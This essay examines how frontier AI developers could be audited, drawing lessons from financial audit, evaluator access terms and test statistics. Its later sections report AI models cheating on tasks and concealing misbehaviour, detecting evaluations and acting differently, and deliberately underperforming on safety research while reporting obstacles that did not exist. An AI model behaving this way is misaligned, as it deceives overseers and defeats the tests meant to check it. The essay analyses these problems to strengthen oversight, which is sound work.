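BEIS, the ministry that had commissioned the study, asked for views on these ideas in July 2019. In January 2026, the government dropped its audit reform bill because of the cost to large companies, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026). AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* notes that the bill contained only a fraction of the proposals made after Carillion. The separation of audit from consulting survived because the firms were prepared to accept it, but the recommendation that would have brought in new competitors did not survive.

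### Too few to fail

Critics of the Big Four audit firms call them "too few to fail". If a regulator closes one of four equal firms, each of the other three has to take on a third more work, compared with about 5 per cent more if there were 20 equal firms. Some clients of the closed firm may also find that conflicts of interest rule out all the others. A regulator will struggle to make a believable threat to close a firm if doing so would leave companies without an auditor.

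In 2005, KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors could have taken it to trial as they had Andersen. Instead, they suspended the prosecution in return for $456 million and an outside monitor. The attorney general said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. He may have been thinking more of KPMG's staff than of its audit clients, so the case suggests but does not prove that the small number of large audit firms protected KPMG.

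The CMA looked for signs that the FRC was holding back on penalties for fear of bringing down a firm, and found none. The FRC told it that lawsuits or a loss of reputation were more likely to bring down a firm than a regulator's penalty. But the FRC's fines amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of a firm's annual UK revenue, so they had never come close to threatening a firm's survival. The CMA thought the FRC could begin to hold back if penalties became much tougher.

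A regulator can still penalize a large firm without closing it. It can ban individual partners or stop the firm from taking new clients. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator banned EY from taking new clients for two years over its audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had reported €1.9 billion that probably never existed. A ban on new clients belongs in the middle of Braithwaite's pyramid of penalties and works even when there are few auditors. This kind of ban would have less effect on an AI evaluator, which may already work with every major developer.

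### What large auditors do well

The evidence against big audit firms is weaker than the scandals suggest. GAO found no evidence that the mergers had impaired price competition. It also ran a simulation in which companies chose auditors on price alone, and the Big Four still won 64 per cent of clients, close to their actual 62 per cent. Research on whether the big firms did better audits was inconclusive.

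American inspectors find problems much less often in the Big Four's audits than in those of BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports problems in about half of the inspected audits at eight mid-sized firms. These comparisons are rough, because the firms have different clients and inspectors pick the riskier audits. Still, adding smaller auditors would not necessarily improve the average audit.

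Size can also help a firm resist pressure. A firm with 1,000 equal clients loses 0.1 per cent of its income when one leaves, while a firm with ten loses a tenth. (Enron shows the limits of this argument, since Andersen had thousands of clients and still gave way to one of them. The Houston office that handled the account depended on it much more than the firm did.)

Academics often define audit quality as the chance that an auditor both finds a problem and reports it. This definition helps explain why forced rotation has costs. Suppose an auditor that has spent ten years at a company finds 80 per cent of serious problems but reports only 60 per cent of those, so it exposes 48 per cent of them overall. A newcomer that finds only half of the problems but reports 90 per cent of those exposes 45 per cent. In this example, rotation slightly reduces the share of problems exposed, and it would help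 only if the newcomer quickly learned to find more of them.

### When the clients are few as well

The Big Four have thousands of clients. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen developers and not many more groups that can assess them, so both sides of the market are concentrated. An evaluator that works with five developers loses a fifth of what it can study if one of them ends the relationship.

Developers currently have more bargaining power than evaluators because no federal law requires them to get an audit. A legal requirement would make a good evaluator harder to pressure. It would also make the evaluator harder to remove, since suspending it could leave a developer unable to release anything.

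GAO described how an oil company that wanted to change auditors might find only one available, even with four large firms in business. The same thing could happen to an AI developer. Suppose the law requires an audit before each major release, and four evaluators have the skills to assess biological risk:

- Evaluator A designed the developer's biology tests, so it would be marking its own work.
- Evaluator B earns consulting fees from the developer.
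- Evaluator C has staff embedded at the developer's main rival, and the developer is afraid of leaks.
- Evaluator D has no conflict and gets the job.

If D wants another month of testing, the developer cannot replace it with a more obliging auditor. This helps D stay independent, but it also means D can be slow or careless without losing the work. If the regulator discovered that D had skipped important tests in an earlier audit, suspending D would block the release, perhaps for months, and the developer would lobby hard for an exemption. The least harmful option might be to bring in C, whose conflict of interest threatens confidentiality rather than the honesty of the audit. C would have to keep its team at the rival entirely separate from the new one, and a small nonprofit may not have enough staff to do that.

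A few more evaluators would make it much less likely that all of them have a conflict with a given developer. If each has a three-in-four chance of a conflict, the chance that all four do is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. With eight evaluators it falls to 10 per cent, and with twelve to 3 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because evaluators tend to get their experience at the same few companies and so have the same conflicts.

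A developer could also create conflicts of interest on purpose. It could give small consulting jobs to the evaluators it feared most, which would disqualify them and leave the most lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by requiring its approval for any paid work that evaluators do for developers they might later have to audit.

### How new evaluators could enter

AI audit has the same barriers that GAO found in financial audit: a shortage of expert staff, the cost of growing, the risk of lawsuits, and clients' preference for familiar names. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team can't audit a role on the development team unless it has someone to match that role. By this standard, a group that knows only biology could not audit a whole developer, and a new group would need a large budget before winning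 its first contract.

Access is another barrier for new auditors. Any accountant can learn on the books of a small company before moving up to a large one. Evaluators can get some practice on the public versions of frontier models, but they can learn how a developer's internal systems work only if the developer gives them access. METR's place in Anthropic's top access tier gives it experience that competitors cannot get elsewhere, and each audit makes it harder to replace. METR has done nothing wrong by accepting, but a developer that wants credible checks should open the same tier to other groups, and a regulator could require this.

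Under the CMA's plan for joint audits, two firms would share the audit and both would be responsible for the opinion. The smaller firm would gain experience that could help it win the next contract. At an AI developer, an experienced evaluator could lead while a newer one, with the same access, tested the safeguards independently. This would cost more, take up more of the developer's time, and let more people see sensitive material.

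Larger companies could enter faster. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and ignore, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. His firm sells evaluations, so he has a reason to say this, but an outsider with a background in software security may well notice things that the current groups miss. GAO saw a related danger in financial audit. When one firm dominates an industry, its reading of the rules can become the standard one, and any mistake in it spreads across the industry. If every developer relied on one evaluator's method for detecting deceptive models, a model that could evade it at one company might evade it at all of them.

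### Whether one standards body would repeat the problem

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would certify auditors, so it could decide who enters the market, much as the accountancy profession once could. If it required several years of work inside frontier developers, almost nobody would qualify except the groups that already have access, even though the rule would look like a reasonable test of competence.

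A single rulebook, though, has the advantage of making audits comparable. The PCAOB is also a single body, and Congress created it because competing audit firms had failed to police one another. The old system was weak because accountants ran it and paid for it. The planned Authority would share at least the first of these faults, since developers would run it.

Relying on a single body also leaves no backup if that body weakens. The PCAOB's recent troubles began when political appointees changed its membership and budget, and no second inspector was checking the same audits. An AI standards body could reduce this risk by writing one set of rules, having several groups do the testing, and letting new groups qualify through a practical test. For example, it could give applicants a model with hidden flaws that it already knows about, and certify the applicants that find enough of the flaws,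 even if no developer has ever hired them.

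## What auditors must be allowed to see

Even a certified evaluator can find flaws only in what the developer lets it examine. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. By mid-November both had announced their terms, and OpenAI's were much narrower.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

Querying the finished model, as any customer can, shows whether it refuses to help make a pathogen but not why. A model with little capability in biology may give the same answers as a highly capable one with a good filter.

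Auditors can test a version of a model without safeguards to find out whether the model lacks a capability or its safeguards are blocking it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version as well as the final one, along with the raw chain of thought, the text a model generates while working on a problem. The chain of thought can show that a model has recognised a test, which its answers may not reveal. METR had also read raw chains of thought during its pilot at four developers earlier in the year.

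Even with this, METR could not say whether better behaviour in a later model would mean that the model was safer. Sol had cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour, and METR took some comfort that people had noticed, since a company that catches such things would probably catch something worse. But if a later model misbehaves much less, training may have made it safer or only better at escaping detection, and a tester would see the same good behaviour either way. METR concluded that ordinary pre-release testing cannot show which has happened, because that takes deep access to internal systems.

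Access to training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, would help auditors work out why a model's behaviour changed. Suppose cheating falls sharply halfway through training. An auditor could test the copies from before and after the drop, then search the training data and code for what changed. If the developer had repaired faulty tasks that rewarded cheating, the drop is good news. If it had started penalising the cheating that its monitors caught, the model may have learned to cheat in ways the monitors don't detect.

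Auditors can also use training code to confirm promises that nobody can test from outside. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their chain of thought, because penalising bad intentions in that text can train a model to hide them. Without the code and training records, an auditor has to take the company's word that it has kept to this decision. Access to a model's internals, the numbers inside the network, offers evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes, though the methods for reading them are still immature.

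Incident logs show how models behave in real work, but an auditor who sees only the incidents a developer chooses to share can't tell how many others there were. METR's review of Sol drew on incidents that OpenAI shared with it. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control.

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 of a model's work sessions at random and finds no serious incidents. Provided it would recognise one, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 contains a serious incident. It would learn almost nothing about the other sessions if the developer had picked the sample.

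Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see records of how a company governs itself and allocates its computing power. The computing records could reveal a large training run that the company had not disclosed.

Internal messages show what people at the company knew and when. An auditor looking into the filters missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, would want to know whether anyone had asked why there were no alerts. Interviews are better for finding out what nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Many employees will talk to evaluators only in private because they fear reprisals, as some Boeing employees did.

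### Four levels of assurance

More access should let an auditor draw stronger conclusions. Brundage and colleagues express this in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), published in January 2026:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Their advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, as in the best practice of the time | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
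| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company manages risk more broadly | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a company that is trying to mislead | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

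Ruling out deception is much harder than it looks, because an auditor who samples a company's logs normally assumes that they are complete. To check that no work was left out, the auditor might have to compare the logs with the computing power the company used.

How often auditors look matters as well as how deeply. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, add a review after each major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. Anthropic's filters were missing for eleven months. A thorough audit the month before they disappeared would have found nothing wrong, but an automatic check of the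 settings might have caught the problem on the first day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic wrote in October that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. In the highest tier, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters.

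Anthropic's employees may tell the METR team anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). UA.News reports that the company also encourages employees to share this information.

The other partnerships are at an earlier stage. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty (Accenture's AI business) and has begun talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

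### OpenAI's four assignments

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own assignment:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months on its claims about covert subversion. They can examine relevant code and datasets, see which behaviour earned rewards in training, and send queries to checkpoints.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Within that run METR sets its own priorities and samples checkpoints and monitoring records. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring system.
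- Transluce is reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. The Frontier Model Forum would describe such work as supplementing the developer's staff, so it shouldn't count as an audit.

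Apollo's terms at OpenAI are the closest equivalent to METR's at Anthropic, since both put a team of six on site. Most of the details below about what Apollo may see come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
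| Contact with staff | Employees may share as with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names |
| Internal tools | Roughly those of the risk assessment teams | What the assessment needs; no Slack, according to Von Arx |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Anything too difficult to provide, risky for security or protected as intellectual property |

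The bottom row may matter most. Anthropic is open by default, with three named exceptions. OpenAI's grounds for withholding information are much broader, because a company could describe nearly everything about how it trains a model as intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't judge the motive for withholding something it has never seen. American courts handle a similar problem by requiring a party that withholds documents as privileged to list them and give its reasons, so that the other side can challenge them. OpenAI could give Apollo such a list without revealing any secrets.

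### Did the companies keep their promises?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September his company would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access. Anthropic's terms come close to what the two companies promised, but OpenAI's do not, as thezvi points out. thezvi still welcomes OpenAI's programme and calls the four organisations good choices. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks only for an independent assessment of the company's controls, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

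Von Arx objects to the narrow scopes and says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She points out that nobody has access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request an official statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, says the assessors have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they assess.

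Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before OpenAI's announcement, proposed organising embedded evaluations around specific safety claims, which the evaluator would try to confirm or disprove. An evaluator with four clear claims to test may learn more in four months than one told to look at everything.

OpenAI's reply on standards is weaker, because Anthropic had announced its terms a month earlier and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had asked for the same access as a highly privileged employee. The lack of a standard also doesn't explain the approved list. If Apollo must tell OpenAI before it talks to an employee, that employee can't quietly warn Apollo about something the four claims leave out.

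On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Both companies do fairly well on openness, since Anthropic has named its exceptions and Apollo may report which questions it couldn't assess.

Private interviews are harder to arrange. OpenAI's approved list rules out full privacy, at least for Apollo. Anthropic's employees can speak much more freely, but a conversation with METR on the company's hardware may leave a record that managers could read. Anthropic could promise not to read such records, or METR could hold the interviews elsewhere.

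### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

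Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

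OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. The company also says that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement, which doesn't specify what information the researchers mishandled.

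Outsiders can't tell who is right, because Korbak could have told METR something he shouldn't have even if talking to METR was his job. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but that did not happen. METR was among the four groups OpenAI chose in November.

But candour suffers whichever account is right. An OpenAI employee who reads both learns that people might lose their jobs for talking to evaluators, but not what they are allowed to say. A developer can avoid this by writing down in advance what staff may tell evaluators, as Anthropic has done with its three exceptions. It could also let someone outside the company review the dismissal of any employee who has dealt with evaluators. The reviewer could see the confidential evidence and say publicly whether it supported the company's reasons.

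### Good reasons for withholding, and ways around them

Developers have legitimate secrets. According to one of Reuters' sources, evaluators and companies often disagree because the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. For instance, a new training method may explain both why a model is better than its rivals and why it cheats. Giving more people access also increases the risk of leaks to rivals and gives thieves and spies more potential targets.

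METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The two could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they still found several new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring system. A review can evidently be useful under strict security. But an escort makes it hard to interview anyone in private, so the escort should wait outside during interviews.

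Vetting the evaluators would also be better than vetting the employees they meet. A developer has less need to control which engineers evaluators talk to if it has checked the evaluators' backgrounds, bound them to secrecy and barred them from joining a competitor for a year or two. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on site and under a stricter agreement. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

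Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that nobody outside the developer should read, such as customers' conversations. The developer's own model would be a poor choice if it were the one being audited. The auditor could instead write a program that counts, say, how many users flagged by a filter kept getting answers about dangerous viruses. The developer would run the program and hand over only the count, and the auditor could add some made-up conversations to the data to check that the program had run.

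A model's architecture, the design of its network, is among the most valuable things a developer owns, and an auditor can usually test the model without knowing it. But a new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers instead of text, and evaluators who read the chain of thought would miss that reasoning. Anthropic could tell METR whether a change in architecture had this effect without revealing the architecture.

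Legal privilege needs a different solution. It keeps a company's communications with its lawyers confidential, but in the United States a company usually loses that protection if it shows them to an outsider. If Anthropic gave METR its lawyers' analysis of an incident, someone suing Anthropic could probably demand it too.

The exception for legally privileged material can also keep a lot from auditors. After a data breach, companies often have their lawyers direct the investigation, partly so that the report will be privileged. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, however, so an auditor can still ask for the logs and interview the engineers. Congress could also let AI developers show privileged material to auditors without losing the protection against anyone else, as federal law already does for banks and their regulators.

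### Six people and a bank

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks early. Like a resident examiner, METR's team can follow a problem over time and talk to the people who work on it. But METR is at Anthropic by agreement, while bank examiners are public officials who have a legal right to inspect the bank's records and whom the bank can't remove.

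Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomes the arrangement but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while trying to design its own tests. He thinks the main question is whether Anthropic will admit more evaluators as its models become more capable.

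No human team could read all of the material. Six people reading one exchange a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 185 years to read the 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Auditors would need AI tools and plenty of computing power to search them, so full access is of little use if the developer provides little computing power.

Larger teams can miss things too. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that year that about 110 people from two federal regulators were based at the bank, but none in that office.

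## Where the comparison with financial audit fails: testing systems that nobody fully understands

An examiner in the right office at JPMorgan could have compared the traders' valuations with market prices and seen that they were too favourable. An evaluator at an AI developer often has no equivalent of a market price to compare with. Even if the company shows the evaluator everything, there may be nobody who knows what the model can do, including the people who built it.

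A company's accounts are much easier to check than an AI system. Suppose a company reports that it sold $100 million of goods last year and has $20 million in the bank. Accounting rules define what counts as a sale, and each sale must appear a second time in the books, as cash received or money owed. The auditor can ask the bank about the $20 million, ask customers what they bought, and pick invoices at random from a complete list. Because the year is over, nothing the company does next can change what it sold.

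### What an auditor of a model has to do without

Two competent accountants who apply the same rules to the same sale should arrive at roughly the same figure, but AI evaluators have no agreed measure of dangerous capability. If one evaluator scores a model on virology questions and another watches novices use it in a laboratory, the model could look dangerous in the first test and harmless in the second. Safeguards are also hard to measure. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that refusal rates on single prompts may not show how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model that refuses at first may still give harmful information later in the conversation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of accepting the company's. That would stop a developer from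 picking an easy test, but two honest auditors could still reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

Double-entry bookkeeping makes a false figure hard to hide. A company that invents a $1 million sale must also invent $1 million in cash or customer debts, and an auditor who looks for that money won't find it. An AI developer's test results have no matching entry, so if the company ran a test five times and reported only the best result, no other record would show the discrepancy. Records of computing power come closest to a matching entry, but a single test may use too little to notice.

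Confirmation from outsiders can expose even a skilful fraud. Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020, about a week after two Philippine banks said it was not their customer. An AI auditor can get some similar help, since cloud companies know how much computing power they supplied and customers know about some incidents. But no outside party has a comparable record of what an unreleased model can do. The developer may not know either, and this is probably the deepest difference from accounting. Some of Wirecard's managers knew that the money was missing, whereas an AI developer can tell its auditor everything it knows and still be wrong about its model.

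An auditor also has no complete list of a model's uses to sample from. Brundage and colleagues note that AI is spreading through many sectors at once, while earlier technologies mostly had narrower uses. People will think of more uses after the audit.

The model itself may also change. After assessing GPT-5, METR judged that modest further development of similar models was unlikely to create a risk of automated AI research or of models spreading copies of themselves outside human control. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that nothing critical to those risks had changed in the new model's architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to act on, so METR extended its earlier verdict. Extending a verdict saves a lot of work, but the auditor has to hear about every important change, and a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

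Lastly, a financial audit mostly concerns the past, while people want an AI audit to show whether a model will do harm, and a claim that a model is safe consists almost entirely of predictions. Auditors have trouble even with the some predictions in company accounts, such as what an unfinished building contract will earn. KPMG approved Carillion's accounts in March 2017, and in July the company cut the value of its contracts by £845 million.

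### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 tests and the model passes them all. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have turned up yet. If the chance of failure in each test is p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, finds the highest plausible failure rate by setting that chance to 5 per cent:

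(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
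|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

A popular chatbot answers more than ten million messages a day. Ten thousand useful answers about making a biological weapon could lead to a catastrophe, while as many rude answers would be a nuisance. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, an auditor would need about three million tests without a failure, and a person may have to judge many of the results.

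The rule behind those figures requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure, as O’Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. If the auditor wrote only 60 scenarios and reworded each one 50 times, the 3,000 results would not be independent. In the worst case, all the versions of a scenario would pass or fail together, and the auditor would have only 60 independent tests and an upper bound of 5 per cent.

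Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, warns them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. If an AI auditor's graders notice only half of a model's failures and find none in 3,000 tests, the failure rate could be as high as 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1.

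The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A subgroup might be older patients in a drug trial, or tasks that take an AI agent many hours. If only 60 of the 3,000 tests were that long, the bound for long tasks is 5 per cent, however well the model did on short ones. OpenAI had to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, and now argues that tests should match the length and mix of tasks in real use.

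A low failure rate is also less reassuring when someone is trying to cause the failure. If each attempt to get dangerous help has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker would learn from each attempt, so the real chance could be higher.

All these problems weaken the bound, but a difference between the test and real use can make it meaningless. Suppose a model, unlike a drug in a trial, can detect when it is being tested, and fails only when it does not detect a test. If it detects 90 per cent of the auditor's tests, only 300 of the 3,000 could have revealed a failure, so the upper bound rises to 1 per cent. If it detects every test, even three million clean results put no limit on how often it fails in real use.

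### Measuring evaluation awareness

AI researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". In a 2025 study, nine models read 1,000 transcripts of conversations and agent tasks and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that two human reviewers did better, and that all the models judged transcripts to be tests too often.

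Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer material and 12 models. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical purpose or to measure performance. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another.

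The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means that, given one test and one real conversation chosen at random, it has an 89 per cent chance of rating the test as more test-like. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model in the study scored higher than the company's older ones.

These scores show what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how often models notice tests unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

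Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI document quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Does recognising a test change the result?

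A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. An auditor therefore has to measure both whether the model recognises the test and whether its behaviour changes as a result.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent heeded warnings it came across while working. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

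Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models behaved worse in tests than in real cases, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, though one might expect the opposite. In 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They also wrote this in 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

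The models' success depended most on which test they thought they were in. A model succeeded 61 per cent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when it guessed that the test was about ignoring malicious instructions planted in its material. In the second case, it presumably took the genuine warning for a planted one. Hsu and Arnesen checked the effect of these guesses with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its success rate considerably, and telling it a wrong one lowered it.

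The study covers only six models, matches real cases to tests only roughly, and comes from OpenAI, which made the models. But the finding isn't flattering to OpenAI's tests, and the experiment gives some reason to think the guesses caused part of the difference.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to err in the other direction. In a test that tempts models to cheat, it took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line describing the test as a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls these results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and a single test environment. They don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's experiment, because the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing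 that it was a test.

The error can go either way, so an auditor can't assume that models look safer in tests and mark them down by a fixed amount. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that, in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence can also decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

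### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the standard laboratory emissions test and made the pollution controls work properly during it. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit.

Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions from cars on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015 after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. European regulators later made road tests part of the approval process.

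Volkswagen designed its software to cheat on emissions tests, but an AI model can develop evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize when it is being tested, without anyone intending it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines models that reason about how their work will be graded or overseen. OpenAI says such reasoning increased in o3 and later models during training meant to improve their capabilities. Investigators could trace Volkswagen's deception to particular code and to the people who ordered it. Someone auditing an AI model may find neither, and a developer who denies having trained the model to behave better when tested may be telling the truth.

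Road testing still suggests a remedy. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with Codex logs is the AI equivalent of a road test, but an outside auditor would find it much harder to repeat because only OpenAI holds a full set of those logs, whereas anyone can buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust on a public road. The researchers in West Virginia also knew exactly which gases to measure, while an auditor of an AI system may not know which behaviours to look for.

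### When a weak result means a weak test

A test of dangerous capabilities can also underestimate a model if the testers give it, for example, poor tools, unclear instructions or too few attempts. Researchers call this under-elicitation. A high score is good evidence that the model has a capability, as long as it didn't cheat, but a low score may mean only that the testers failed to elicit it.

GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when OpenAI presented them as safety research rather than work on capabilities. On matched tasks, it met about 10 per cent of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing. Researchers had first noticed signs of the problem in ordinary work, where Astra abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of those sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision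 to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

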